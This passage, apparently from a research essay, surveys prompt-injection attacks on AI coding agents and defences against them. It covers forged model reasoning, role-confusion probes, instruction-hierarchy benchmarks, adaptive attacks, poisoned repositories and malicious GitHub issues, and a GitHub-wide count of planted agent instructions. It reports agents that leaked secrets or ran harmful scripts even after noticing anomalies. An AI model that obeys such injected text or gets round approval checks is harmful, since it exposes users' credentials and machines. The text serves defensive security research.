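The most serious objection to this view is that a useful agent needs permissions that are worth abusing. A patcher that is allowed to edit the login code can fix it or weaken it, and CapScope cannot distinguish between the two edits. Permissions also do little to limit the purposes an agent uses them for. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract.

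An allowed command can also do more than its name suggests. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common program for testing Python code, loads and runs the project's files. This weakens their signing-key example. An attacker who can plant a doctored test can have it replace the key without persuading any agent, because CapScope checks the command that starts the tests but not what the tests do. The protection is more convincing when the attacker controls only text, such as an error message that a test fetches from elsewhere.

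CapScope also does not prevent an agent from leaking private data. An agent that is allowed to read one file and write to another can copy the contents of the first into the second, and CapScope lets agents use search commands that may look outside the folders they have permission to read. GitLost exposed the same weakness in GitHub's product, where the agent had permission both to read private repositories and to post a public comment.

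Supporters reply that permissions are one layer, and Bouras and colleagues recommend adding two more. A sandbox limits what a running program can do. If the tests run in a container with read-only source code and no credentials, a doctored test can't replace the key. Information-flow rules like those in FIDES could stop the leaks.

Each layer has drawbacks. A project that downloads packages during its tests needs some internet access, and every approved domain is a possible route for leaking data. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with fewer controls.

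Neither layer would catch a patcher that weakens the login code, because it leaks nothing and stays within its permissions. The remaining safeguard is whoever reviews the pull request. GitHub's drafts preserve that step, but the product also has an experimental output that merges pull requests automatically once they satisfy the project's rules. If a project turns this on for an agent that reads strangers' issues, its rules should still require a person's approval.

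## Can a model tell where text comes from?

A coding agent might refuse a stranger's request for an access token because its model registers that the request came from an issue and not from the user, or because the request looks like attacks in its training data. A test that only counts refusals can't distinguish between these reasons. If an attacker tries a new kind of request, a model that keeps track of sources should ignore it too, but one that relies on recognising attacks needs to have been trained on something similar.

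Ye and colleagues call these two abilities role perception and attack memorisation, and argue that current defences depend on memorisation. If they are right, training will always lag behind inventive attackers, and projects need limits that don't depend on the model. Training could eventually provide much of the protection, though, if models can learn to track sources reliably.

### Forged reasoning

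Many models write out private reasoning before they answer. This reasoning has its own role, and a model normally trusts it and acts on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether a model would also trust somebody else's text if it sounded like the model's own reasoning. They had another language model write a passage that imitated the target model's style and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They then put the passage in a user message or on a web page. They tried each attack once, without revising it.

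They tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied at most 4% of the time without the forged reasoning, and about 60% of the time on average with it. With the forged reasoning, the rate was more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models.

The researchers then asked an agent with shell access to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the others. When the page also contained forged reasoning, the attack worked 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

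The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forged reasoning that a request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible justification. But when the researchers kept the argument and removed the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have accepted the forged text because it resembled their own reasoning in style.

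### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

To find out what happens inside the model, the researchers used *probes*. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the token in context. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from those numbers, in this case the token's role.

Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. Users tend to ask questions and reasoning tends to sound like analysis, so the probe could learn to recognise the style and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool in turn. Since the words stayed the same, only the tags could teach the probe anything. For a token $t$ with internal state $h_t$, the probe then gives a score such as

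$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the model represents the token as something the user wrote. There are equivalent scores for the other roles.

In a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored the model's reasoning as 85% reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all the tags removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85%, and its Userness was only 2%. Although the probe had learned from tags alone, it responded to the text's style even when the tags contradicted it.

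The same thing happened with text that sounds like a user but comes from a tool, as many injected instructions do. The researchers put users' words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Across four open models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for tool output never exceeded 20%.

These scores also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file, the command stayed the same but the text around it varied. Some versions stated that the command came from the user. Attacks in the group with the lowest Userness succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 70% in the highest group. Among 626 attempts with forged reasoning or a reworded version of it, success rose from 9% to 90% as the text registered more strongly as the model's own reasoning. The researchers could measure these scores before the model began its reply.

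This is strong evidence that style confuses these models about roles, but weaker evidence that the confusion is unavoidable. The probes could learn the tags from neutral web text, so the tags leave a trace inside the model, and training might teach a model to give that trace more weight. The probes also covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies that develop closed models can run the probes on those.

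Teaching a model to spot forgeries instead would have a drawback. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that distrusts any text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as suspicious will hesitate when the user requests an upload.

Even a model that identified roles perfectly could make mistakes with GitHub issues. RyotaK's issue imitated an error message, and Claude fetched it with a tool. A model that recognised it as tool output could still have followed it, because agents have to deal with real error messages. An agent also needs to know whether a stranger wrote the tool output, which the role doesn't show.

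### Does a written label help?

The harness could add the missing information by writing the source next to the text. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels affect models' choices. In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose its next action based on a mixture of evidence, such as the user's request, current records and old notes. The prompt included a policy on which sources could determine the action.

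In one task, the right action was to exchange some of a customer's items. The researchers added a sentence saying that the agent should cancel the order instead. They made two versions that differed only in the label, which described the sentence's source as trusted and current in one and as untrusted and external in the other. They did the same with sentences that supported the right action.

Changing the label changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases when the sentence competed with the right answer, and in 1.7% of cases when it supported the right answer. The 5.4% isn't an error rate, and a higher or lower figure wouldn't necessarily be better, because a model would score zero whether it always ignored the competing sentence or always obeyed it.

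The error rates are more informative. An error here means that the model didn't choose the original right answer.

| Model | Errors without the competing sentence | Errors when its label says "trusted" | Errors when its label says "untrusted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
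| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

A competing sentence raised the average error rate by 5.5 percentage points when it was labelled trusted and by 2.8 points when it was labelled untrusted, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the effect. Llama used the label well, while Qwen3-30B made almost as many mistakes with either label.

The written policy helped some models much more than others. Without it, Mistral's error rate with untrusted sentences rose from 2.7% to 20.8%, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. A harness that labels its inputs should therefore also explain the labels to the model, and its developer should check that the model they use acts on the explanation.

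Models can also rely more on untrusted text when better evidence is missing. In a task about airline baggage, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. In 2.4% of comparisons, removing the authorised evidence led to an error that disappeared when the unauthorised evidence was removed too. A coding agent could make the same mistake if it lost the user's request from a long context but kept a stranger's GitHub issue.

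The experiment provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because the added sentences only stated claims, whereas an attacker would try to make them persuasive. The labels were also ordinary words in the prompt, which an attacker could copy unless the harness prevented it. Liao and colleagues filled the tasks with conflicting evidence on purpose, so the rates don't show how often agents make these mistakes in normal work.

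### When a tool contradicts the user

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, gives a much better picture of recent models. It contains 2,323 tests in which two instructions conflict. In 499, the user contradicts the system prompt, and in 1,824, an instruction in a tool's output contradicts what the user wants. In one group of tests, a simulated coding agent analyses a repository and finds the conflicting instruction in its README. The model passes if it follows the higher-ranking instruction.

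The researchers tested 32 configurations, counting a model separately for each reasoning setting, and ran every test five times. The table shows some of the results, with two categories of tool test in the last columns.

| Model | User against system prompt | Tool against user | Tool asks for a change of format | Tool asks for disclosure of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
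| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% | 43.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% | 30.5% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.3% |

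Grok's results show why developers shouldn't judge an agent by how well it follows its system prompt. The model passed 92.7% of the tests where the user caused the conflict, but only 61.2% of those where a tool did.

The last two columns give evidence about memorisation. The format tests contain harmless instructions, such as to answer in another language. A model that ignored instructions because they came from a tool should ignore harmless ones as reliably as dangerous ones. GPT-4o passed nearly every disclosure test but failed most of the format tests, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise dangerous requests. But it may instead have identified the source of the instructions and followed them because they seemed harmless.

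Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 passed every tool test, including the harmless ones, so their success is harder to explain as memorising dangers. These results are the study's best support for relying on training. GPT-5.4 also improved from 81.2% to 97.2% with reasoning set to medium, so reasoning seems to help it handle conflicts that it gets wrong when it answers immediately.

The models mostly didn't get these scores by refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 successful responses to tool conflicts, a judge model rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it.

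The way the instruction was presented still affected the results. The average pass rate was 75.4% when the instruction followed the tool's ordinary output, 69.6% when the text imitated the end of the tool's output, and 64.0% when it also acknowledged the legitimate content and asked the model to switch tasks. A detailed warning in the system prompt helped some models far more than others. Grok's pass rate rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

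The researchers wrote all these attacks in advance and didn't revise them when a model resisted. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score therefore shows that it could handle 1,824 prepared tests, but not how it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

### Attackers who keep trying

Willison cited *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) as evidence against relying on filters and training. The researchers attacked each of 12 published defences by repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising attempts. Language models automated much of this search. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

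Spotlighting marks untrusted text for the model. Fixed attacks in the AgentDojo simulator succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a descendant of SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to respect the boundary between instructions and data, failed in every case tested. The attacks on these two trained defences mostly imitated system prompts, so they seem to have exploited the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured with probes.

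Human participants defeated every challenge in the competition. On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the participants collectively. One successful automated attack claimed that a company policy required extra steps before the agent could carry out the user's request. Khan had used a similar pretext in the test issue for Cline.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and many attempts because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences at all. This is a reasonable way to test a claim of near-perfect security, but it doesn't show what an attacker with limited time and money would achieve.

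A test from April 2026 gives a better sense of how long an attack can take. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. The table counts a defence as broken when a reply scored at least 0.9 on their leak scale, which roughly means that it revealed all three secrets.

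| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | Broken in round 39 |
| Rules telling the model to protect secrets | Broken in round 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | Broken in round 84 |
| A written ranking of system prompt and user | Broken in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the main prompt | Broken in round 277 |
| Software that blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |

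None of these defences had broken after 25 rounds. The one with security rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only a fragment, once in 250 attacks, so a short test would have made it look almost safe.

The software filter's perfect result may overstate its protection, because the researchers detected leaks by searching for exact matches, as the filter did. An encoded secret could have escaped both. Guan got past GitHub's scanner because the scanner recognised credentials only in their usual format. The other defences failed when each was used alone, but when the researchers combined them all without the output filter, the worst score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10. Revealing one secret was worth 0.30, so on this measure the combination leaked no secrets.

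A bigger problem in applying this test to GitHub issues is that the attacker was a user talking directly to a chatbot, and the researchers had turned off Gemini's own safety filters. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) looks at indirect injection instead. It compares seven defences on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. On another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 11.5 percentage points.

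The same study suggests that training can help. Its own method, RETA, teaches a model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from the user's task. The model trains on attacks generated by an automated attacker, which earns extra reward for finding new kinds of attack. RETA kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

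The reward for variety addresses a weakness seen in an earlier experiment, where the attacker settled on two templates that worked. Training on its attacks taught the model to resist those templates, but the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA also depends less on identifying the speaker. Even if an issue convincingly imitates the user, uploading secrets doesn't follow from a request to fix a spreadsheet converter. Teaching a model to recognise this seems promising. But the encouraging results come from RETA's designers, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked also had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

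### Newer models and fewer attempts

AI labs can reply that these attacks succeeded against older models. GPT-4o passed 61.7% of the tool tests by McCauley and colleagues, while GPT-5.2 passed 89.3% and GPT-5.4 passed 97.2%, both with medium reasoning. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra suggest further progress.

They can also reply that real attackers don't get so many attempts. The defences that broke in the April test did so after about 390 to 2,770 attacks. Maintainers would notice a stranger opening 390 odd issues long before one worked.

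An attacker can rehearse, which weakens the argument about attempts. A public project's workflow file often shows which agent the project uses, along with the agent's prompt and tools. Khan rehearsed on a copy of Cline's repository, where the maintainers could not notice the attempts. An attacker who does this might need to open only one real issue. Rehearsal costs money, though, and the model's provider might spot an account that sends hundreds of attacks. Rehearsal is also harder if the project keeps its prompt private.

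The argument about newer models is more convincing, but nobody in these studies tested it properly.

| Study | Newest models attacked or tested | Where the misleading text was | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5 | User messages and web pages | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B and others | Labelled evidence in the prompt | No |
| McCauley and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | User messages and tool output | No |
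| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | User messages and tool output | Yes |
| Deep and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User messages | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B | Tool output | Yes |

None of these papers tested GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. When they put instructions in tool output, they used only fixed attacks on the most recent models they tested, and used adaptive attacks on older or smaller models.

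Deep and colleagues ran their adaptive attacker against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no added defence. Both eventually revealed all three secrets. GPT-5.4 took 10 rounds to reach its highest score and Claude took 300, which suggests that some models can resist these attacks for much longer. But each model also served as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was less effective at attacking.

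OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red comes closest to what is missing, although OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra.

### A test that could settle the question

A better test would give a current model the same harmless instruction, such as to add a line to a project's change log, sometimes from the user and sometimes in an issue the agent had fetched. For each source, the researchers would vary the wording so that it sounded like a user, like the model's own reasoning or like neither.

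Let $p(s, f)$ be the share of runs in which the agent follows an instruction from source $s$ written in style $f$. Then

$$\text{source effect} = p(\text{user}, f) - p(\text{issue}, f)$$

$$\text{style effect} = p(\text{issue}, \text{user-like}) - p(\text{issue}, \text{neutral})$$

A model that tracks sources would have a source effect near 1 in every style and a style effect near 0. A model that mostly went by style would have a small source effect and a large style effect. Because the instruction is harmless, the model couldn't do well just by recognising dangerous requests. The task should also require some facts from the issue, so that an agent can't succeed by ignoring it.

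An independent attacker would then revise the wording over several thousand attempts, using methods that the model's developers hadn't trained against. The researchers would report how the attacker's success rate changed with the number of attempts, since a single average wouldn't show this. The company could run role probes on the same texts to see whether the model represented their source correctly or merely refused.

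For GitHub, the test would need another version in which both instructions arrive as tool output, one from a maintainer and one from a stranger, and the harness labels each with its author. A model could pass the test that sets a user's instruction against an issue's and still fail this one, because both instructions have the same role and only the stated author differs. If the attacker's success kept rising with more attempts in either version, a project that reads strangers' issues would still need enforcement outside the model, even if the model's average score was high.

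## Can instructions be separated from data when the task is to follow a document?

A model that tracked sources perfectly would still have trouble with the request "set up this project". The developer wants a result, but the steps are in a README that somebody else wrote. The request "fix this issue" has the same problem. An agent that never acted on anything in these documents couldn't do either job.

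Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma. They took 500 real READMEs, planted instructions in them to leak a private file, and had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, work through samples of them. The agent sent the file to the researchers' server in up to 85% of attempts.

They also asked 15 people to review some of the READMEs for clarity, and nobody identified the planted instructions as suspicious. People who were looking for an attack would probably do better. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for danger, it flagged 90% of the READMEs with a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. It flagged only 30% when the instruction was in a linked file. So a model can often recognise a bad instruction if it sees the text, at least when the instruction is as out of place as one to leak a private file during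 an installation.

### Specifying a task and widening it

A document *specifies* a task when it fills in how to do what the user asked, and *widens* the task when it adds something the user didn't ask for. If the user asks an agent to set up a project, a list of packages to install specifies the task, while an instruction to upload a private file widens it. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lets users delegate authority to a document for some purposes and not others.

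Let $A$ be the set of effects that the user's request allows, and let $F(s)$ be everything that step $s$ actually does to files, programs and networks. The step specifies the task if

$$F(s) \subseteq A$$

and widens it otherwise. In the invented bug report, running the project's own script and adding a label are within $A$, and posting the access token is not. The script that the stranger might attach is harder to place, because nobody knows what it does until they read it or run it.

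The distinction is sound, but an agent seldom knows either $A$ or $F(s)$. Users don't write down $A$. Someone who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to install packages, but may have no opinion about which servers the packages come from. $F(s)$ can be hidden too, since a short command that runs a script could do almost anything.

### When the issue is the attack

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests agents on issues that are themselves malicious requests. The developer wants the agent to deal with the issue, but doing what it describes would be harmful, so a rule that the user outranks the issue is little help.

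Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers turned six legitimate issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious ones. They put the harmful request in places such as the issue's text, a comment or a PDF, and gave every version to six combinations of agent and model, using Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%). Nearly all the refusals came from the models rather than the software around them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the two GPT models and blocked more of the high-impact actions.

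Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) breaks down the success rate by what the issue asked for:

| Request in the issue | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a package | 96.6% |
| Change the configuration | 84.7% |
| Add a hidden script that keeps running | 59.8% |
| Use up the machine's resources | 24.9% |

The agents seem to have had some sense of what belongs in a bug fix. Legitimate issues often require a new package, but almost none require exhausting a machine's memory. Yet the agents added a hidden script that keeps running more than half the time, though no ordinary bug fix needs one. Promptfoo warns that the 66.5% figure covers variants of only six issues under a single task prompt, so it is weak evidence of how agents would handle issues in real projects.

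Sometimes the requested repair is itself harmful. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes a scenario in which a malicious report leads a repair agent to reintroduce a vulnerability the project had already fixed, and two automated reviewers miss it. The developer asked the agent to make the change in the report, and it does so. To refuse, it would need to know why the code it is changing was there.

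### Setting up a project from its own instructions

For the other common request, Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, told agents to read a project's files and install what the project needed. They put a trap in the documentation, the dependency list or the build settings, and tested nine combinations of harness and model.

The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names nearly every time but were much worse at judging where a package came from. When the README pointed to an unfamiliar external server, three of the nine combinations refused in all ten runs, and the other six installed the package every time. Companies often keep private packages on their own servers, so such an instruction looks normal. Whether the instruction is within $A$ depends on who runs the server, which the agent can't verify from the README.

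In all nine combinations, the agent refused every time when only an error message suggested a package. The agents noticed that the package was missing from the project's own documentation. So these agents reject some instructions, but they are less cautious about instructions in a file that is supposed to contain them.

The harness also mattered. Sonnet 4.6 refused the external server in all ten runs with GitHub's Copilot CLI and in none with Claude Code. When the server was on the developer's own machine, Opus 4.8 did better with Claude Code, catching the attack in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this second result to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command. That's plausible, but changing the harness also changes the system prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pause.

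### How the user's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks the same and varied the user's request. They poisoned each of 20 real repositories in two ways, with code that tried to send a secret to an outside server. On each poisoned version, they tested every combination of four tasks, four phrasings of each task and three sets of extra guidance for the agent, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, could run any command without asking permission.

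| Request | Where the attack was | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | Configuration file | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | Test file | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | Test file | 8.6% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when they asked for a bug fix, although the poisoned file was of the same kind. An agent fixing a bug chooses which code to run and may never reach the poisoned test, but a request to run the tests includes that file. When agents read the poisoned file, they raised an alarm in 35.7% of the setup runs and only 11.3% of the test runs. Zhu and colleagues think agents treat configuration files as something to check and test files as something to execute. The difference in location might also explain part of this gap.

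Phrasing had a smaller effect. The paper compared its standard wording with chatty, terse and typo-filled versions, based on prompts that people had posted on social media. Only the terse version made a statistically clear difference, reducing the odds of a successful attack by 29%. Of the paper's two explanations, the one that fits better is that the agent did less. In one example, it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six. Developers who shorten their requests for safety would therefore leave more work unfinished. The paper also suggests that vague requests made agents explore more and so discover the attack, but agents given terse requests were no more likely to read the poisoned file or raise an alarm.

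Adding security rules to the agent's guidance produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the harmful code had run.

### Attacks with no instruction to ignore

In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the user's own request sets off the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent of anything. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of attack. Its software looks for code that a legitimate task will run, hides something harmful there and revises the disguise if the agent notices it. The attack could leak data, delete files, replace security-sensitive values or add a backdoor. The software succeeded in 384 of 536 attempts on four agents, and the 384 poisoned repositories became a benchmark called TrojanBench.

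When the same repositories were given to other combinations of harness and model, the attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time against Claude Code with Opus 5 and 63.5% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are higher than a random poisoned project would produce, because every attack had already worked on at least one agent. Still, 63.5% is high for a model that had rarely failed OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool output may help little when the danger is in code that the user wants it to run.

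Changing the model within one harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness around one model moved it by at most 9.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the model first. Bagmar and Saraf found much larger harness effects on single attacks, but these went in opposite directions for different attacks, so they would partly cancel out in an average. Someone worried about a particular attack should therefore test the exact combination of model and harness they use.

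### Two ordinary-looking projects

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, demonstrates an attack on a developer who asked Claude Code to get a new project running. Claude read the setup notes, hit a routine error and ran the command that the notes gave for first-time setup. The command started a script that fetched a value from the internet and executed it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine.

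The harmful command was never in the repository, so nobody could have found it by reading the files, and the attacker could replace it at any time. The project's error message also recommended the setup command. Bagmar and Saraf's agents had refused an installation that appeared only in an error message, but here the README seemed to confirm it. The README added no real confirmation, because the same person had written both.

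The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, from July 2026, targeted agents that approve their own commands. Agents are given this ability because users find it tiresome to confirm every step and can't leave a long job running if it keeps stopping. In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI classifier runs the commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. Codex's auto-review makes similar decisions about requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

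The researchers altered a copy of an open-source library and asked the agents to test its security. The README recommended running a script as a security check before submitting changes. The script mentioned well-known checking tools but also started a harmful program, and another file made that program look legitimate. Claude Code ran the script with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex ran it with GPT-5.5. The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate.

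Judged by its wording, an instruction to run a security check clearly just adds detail to "perform security testing". Only its effects went beyond that task. In some runs the models had evidence of this. Sonnet 5 noticed that the files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway.

The AI Now Institute concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted material. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* quotes Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, who agrees that training won't remove the weakness but denies that this rules out using AI for defence. He blames setups that put untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process with only a classifier to protect them. His view permits more uses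 of agents than the institute's does, since an agent reviewing code for security rarely needs the developer's passwords.

### Judging effects instead of wording

If the problem is that $F(s)$ is hidden, the harness could observe it directly. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence that monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or a network connection. A reassuring README does not affect this monitoring. In the 0DIN case, a monitor could detect the script's connection to an unknown machine and block it.

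Somebody still has to decide which effects are normal. Setting up a project can involve dozens of downloads, so a strict rule blocks legitimate installations, while a loose one leaves openings for attackers. Checking effects on the machine also addresses only part of the problem. The researchers tested *AgentBouncer* on 340 attacks, but left out categories from an earlier collection that didn't attack the system, such as code that fails to handle some cases. System calls also wouldn't reveal that an agent was misusing its permission to edit code.

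Bagmar and Saraf wrote a narrower check, about 400 lines of code, that examines a package's name, source and version before Claude Code installs it. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried it on, and its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. They had designed it for those attacks, and it covers only one way of installing packages, so new attacks would probably get past it more often. But it takes little enough code that harnesses should include something like it.

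### Showing, asking and refusing

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script downloads. This would have exposed their own attack to a developer who could read the result. The harness would have to save the downloaded text and run that exact copy, or the attacker could change it after the user looked. Users can't read a compiled program, and a legitimate installation may involve thousands of lines, so a short description of the effects would be more useful, such as "this script downloads a command from an unknown server and runs it".

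The harness could instead interrupt only when a step seems to go beyond the request. That takes less of the user's attention, but it relies on noticing the step in time. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code installed package versions with known security flaws in all 30 runs, then pointed out the flaws in 28 of them. It could identify the flaws, but nothing had prompted it to do so before installing. When told to check versions first, Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten runs, up from two in ten without the instruction.

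Zhu and colleagues recommend blocking execution whenever the agent raises an alarm. This seems the most obvious improvement for automatic approval, because an agent that has detected a mismatch shouldn't continue. Blocking would cause some needless stops, although Bagmar and Saraf saw no false alarms on the few clean projects they tried. An agent stopped overnight would have to leave the job unfinished until someone answered.

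Some refusals are worth accepting even when nothing looks suspicious. For example, an agent could read an unfamiliar repository freely but decline to run its code on a machine that holds credentials. Planning the whole job before reading the documents wouldn't remove the need for this restriction, because the plan depends on what they contain. The developer could no longer set up the project with a one-line request and would have to provide an isolated environment, where some tests won't work without a network or a password.

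In Kao and colleagues' tests, one agent, OpenDevin, accepted the planted instruction, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its container blocked the connection. The AI Now Institute points out that containers and sandboxes have their own flaws, including two disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. An agent that escapes can do less damage if the developer's credentials are on a different machine.

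## How common are real attacks, and do they work?

Isolated environments and interrupted jobs slow a project down and reduce the useful work it gets done. How much of this a project should accept depends on how often people attack coding agents and how often they succeed. Researchers' demonstrations show only that an attack is possible. In 2026, several groups searched GitHub and the open web for instructions that other people had planted.

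### 43 attacks in 142.7 million items

Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text addressed to AI agents in every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. To cover comments and the preceding months, they added about 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity.

In a trial on one month of data, a search for suspicious phrases found 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, such as security reports that quoted an attack. The researchers therefore searched for hidden text instead. Their software extracted HTML comments and dropped the markers that common GitHub bots leave behind. About 4.9 million items still had hidden text, most of it harmless material such as notes to human editors. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these items as possibly aimed at an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141.

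The researchers then compared the hidden text with each project's templates, including versions from the past year. Many projects use these forms, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and they often contain hidden guidance for whoever fills them in. Without this check, one sentence in a template would count as hundreds of injections by hundreds of people. In 7,890 of the 13,141 items (60%), all the hidden text came from a template.

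They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand, looking at each item in full and at the project around it, and kept 2,281. Of these, 43 were attacks, which they defined as text intended to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. That is about one attack in 3.3 million items.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of those were. The model had put the other 11 attacks in a milder category. An automatic count would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

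### What the attackers wanted

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A fake update to a labelling agent's instructions, asking it to print its environment variables |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Issues that required any agent working on them to star all of the author's projects first |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A fake note telling a triage agent that somebody had already reviewed the issue and it should pass |

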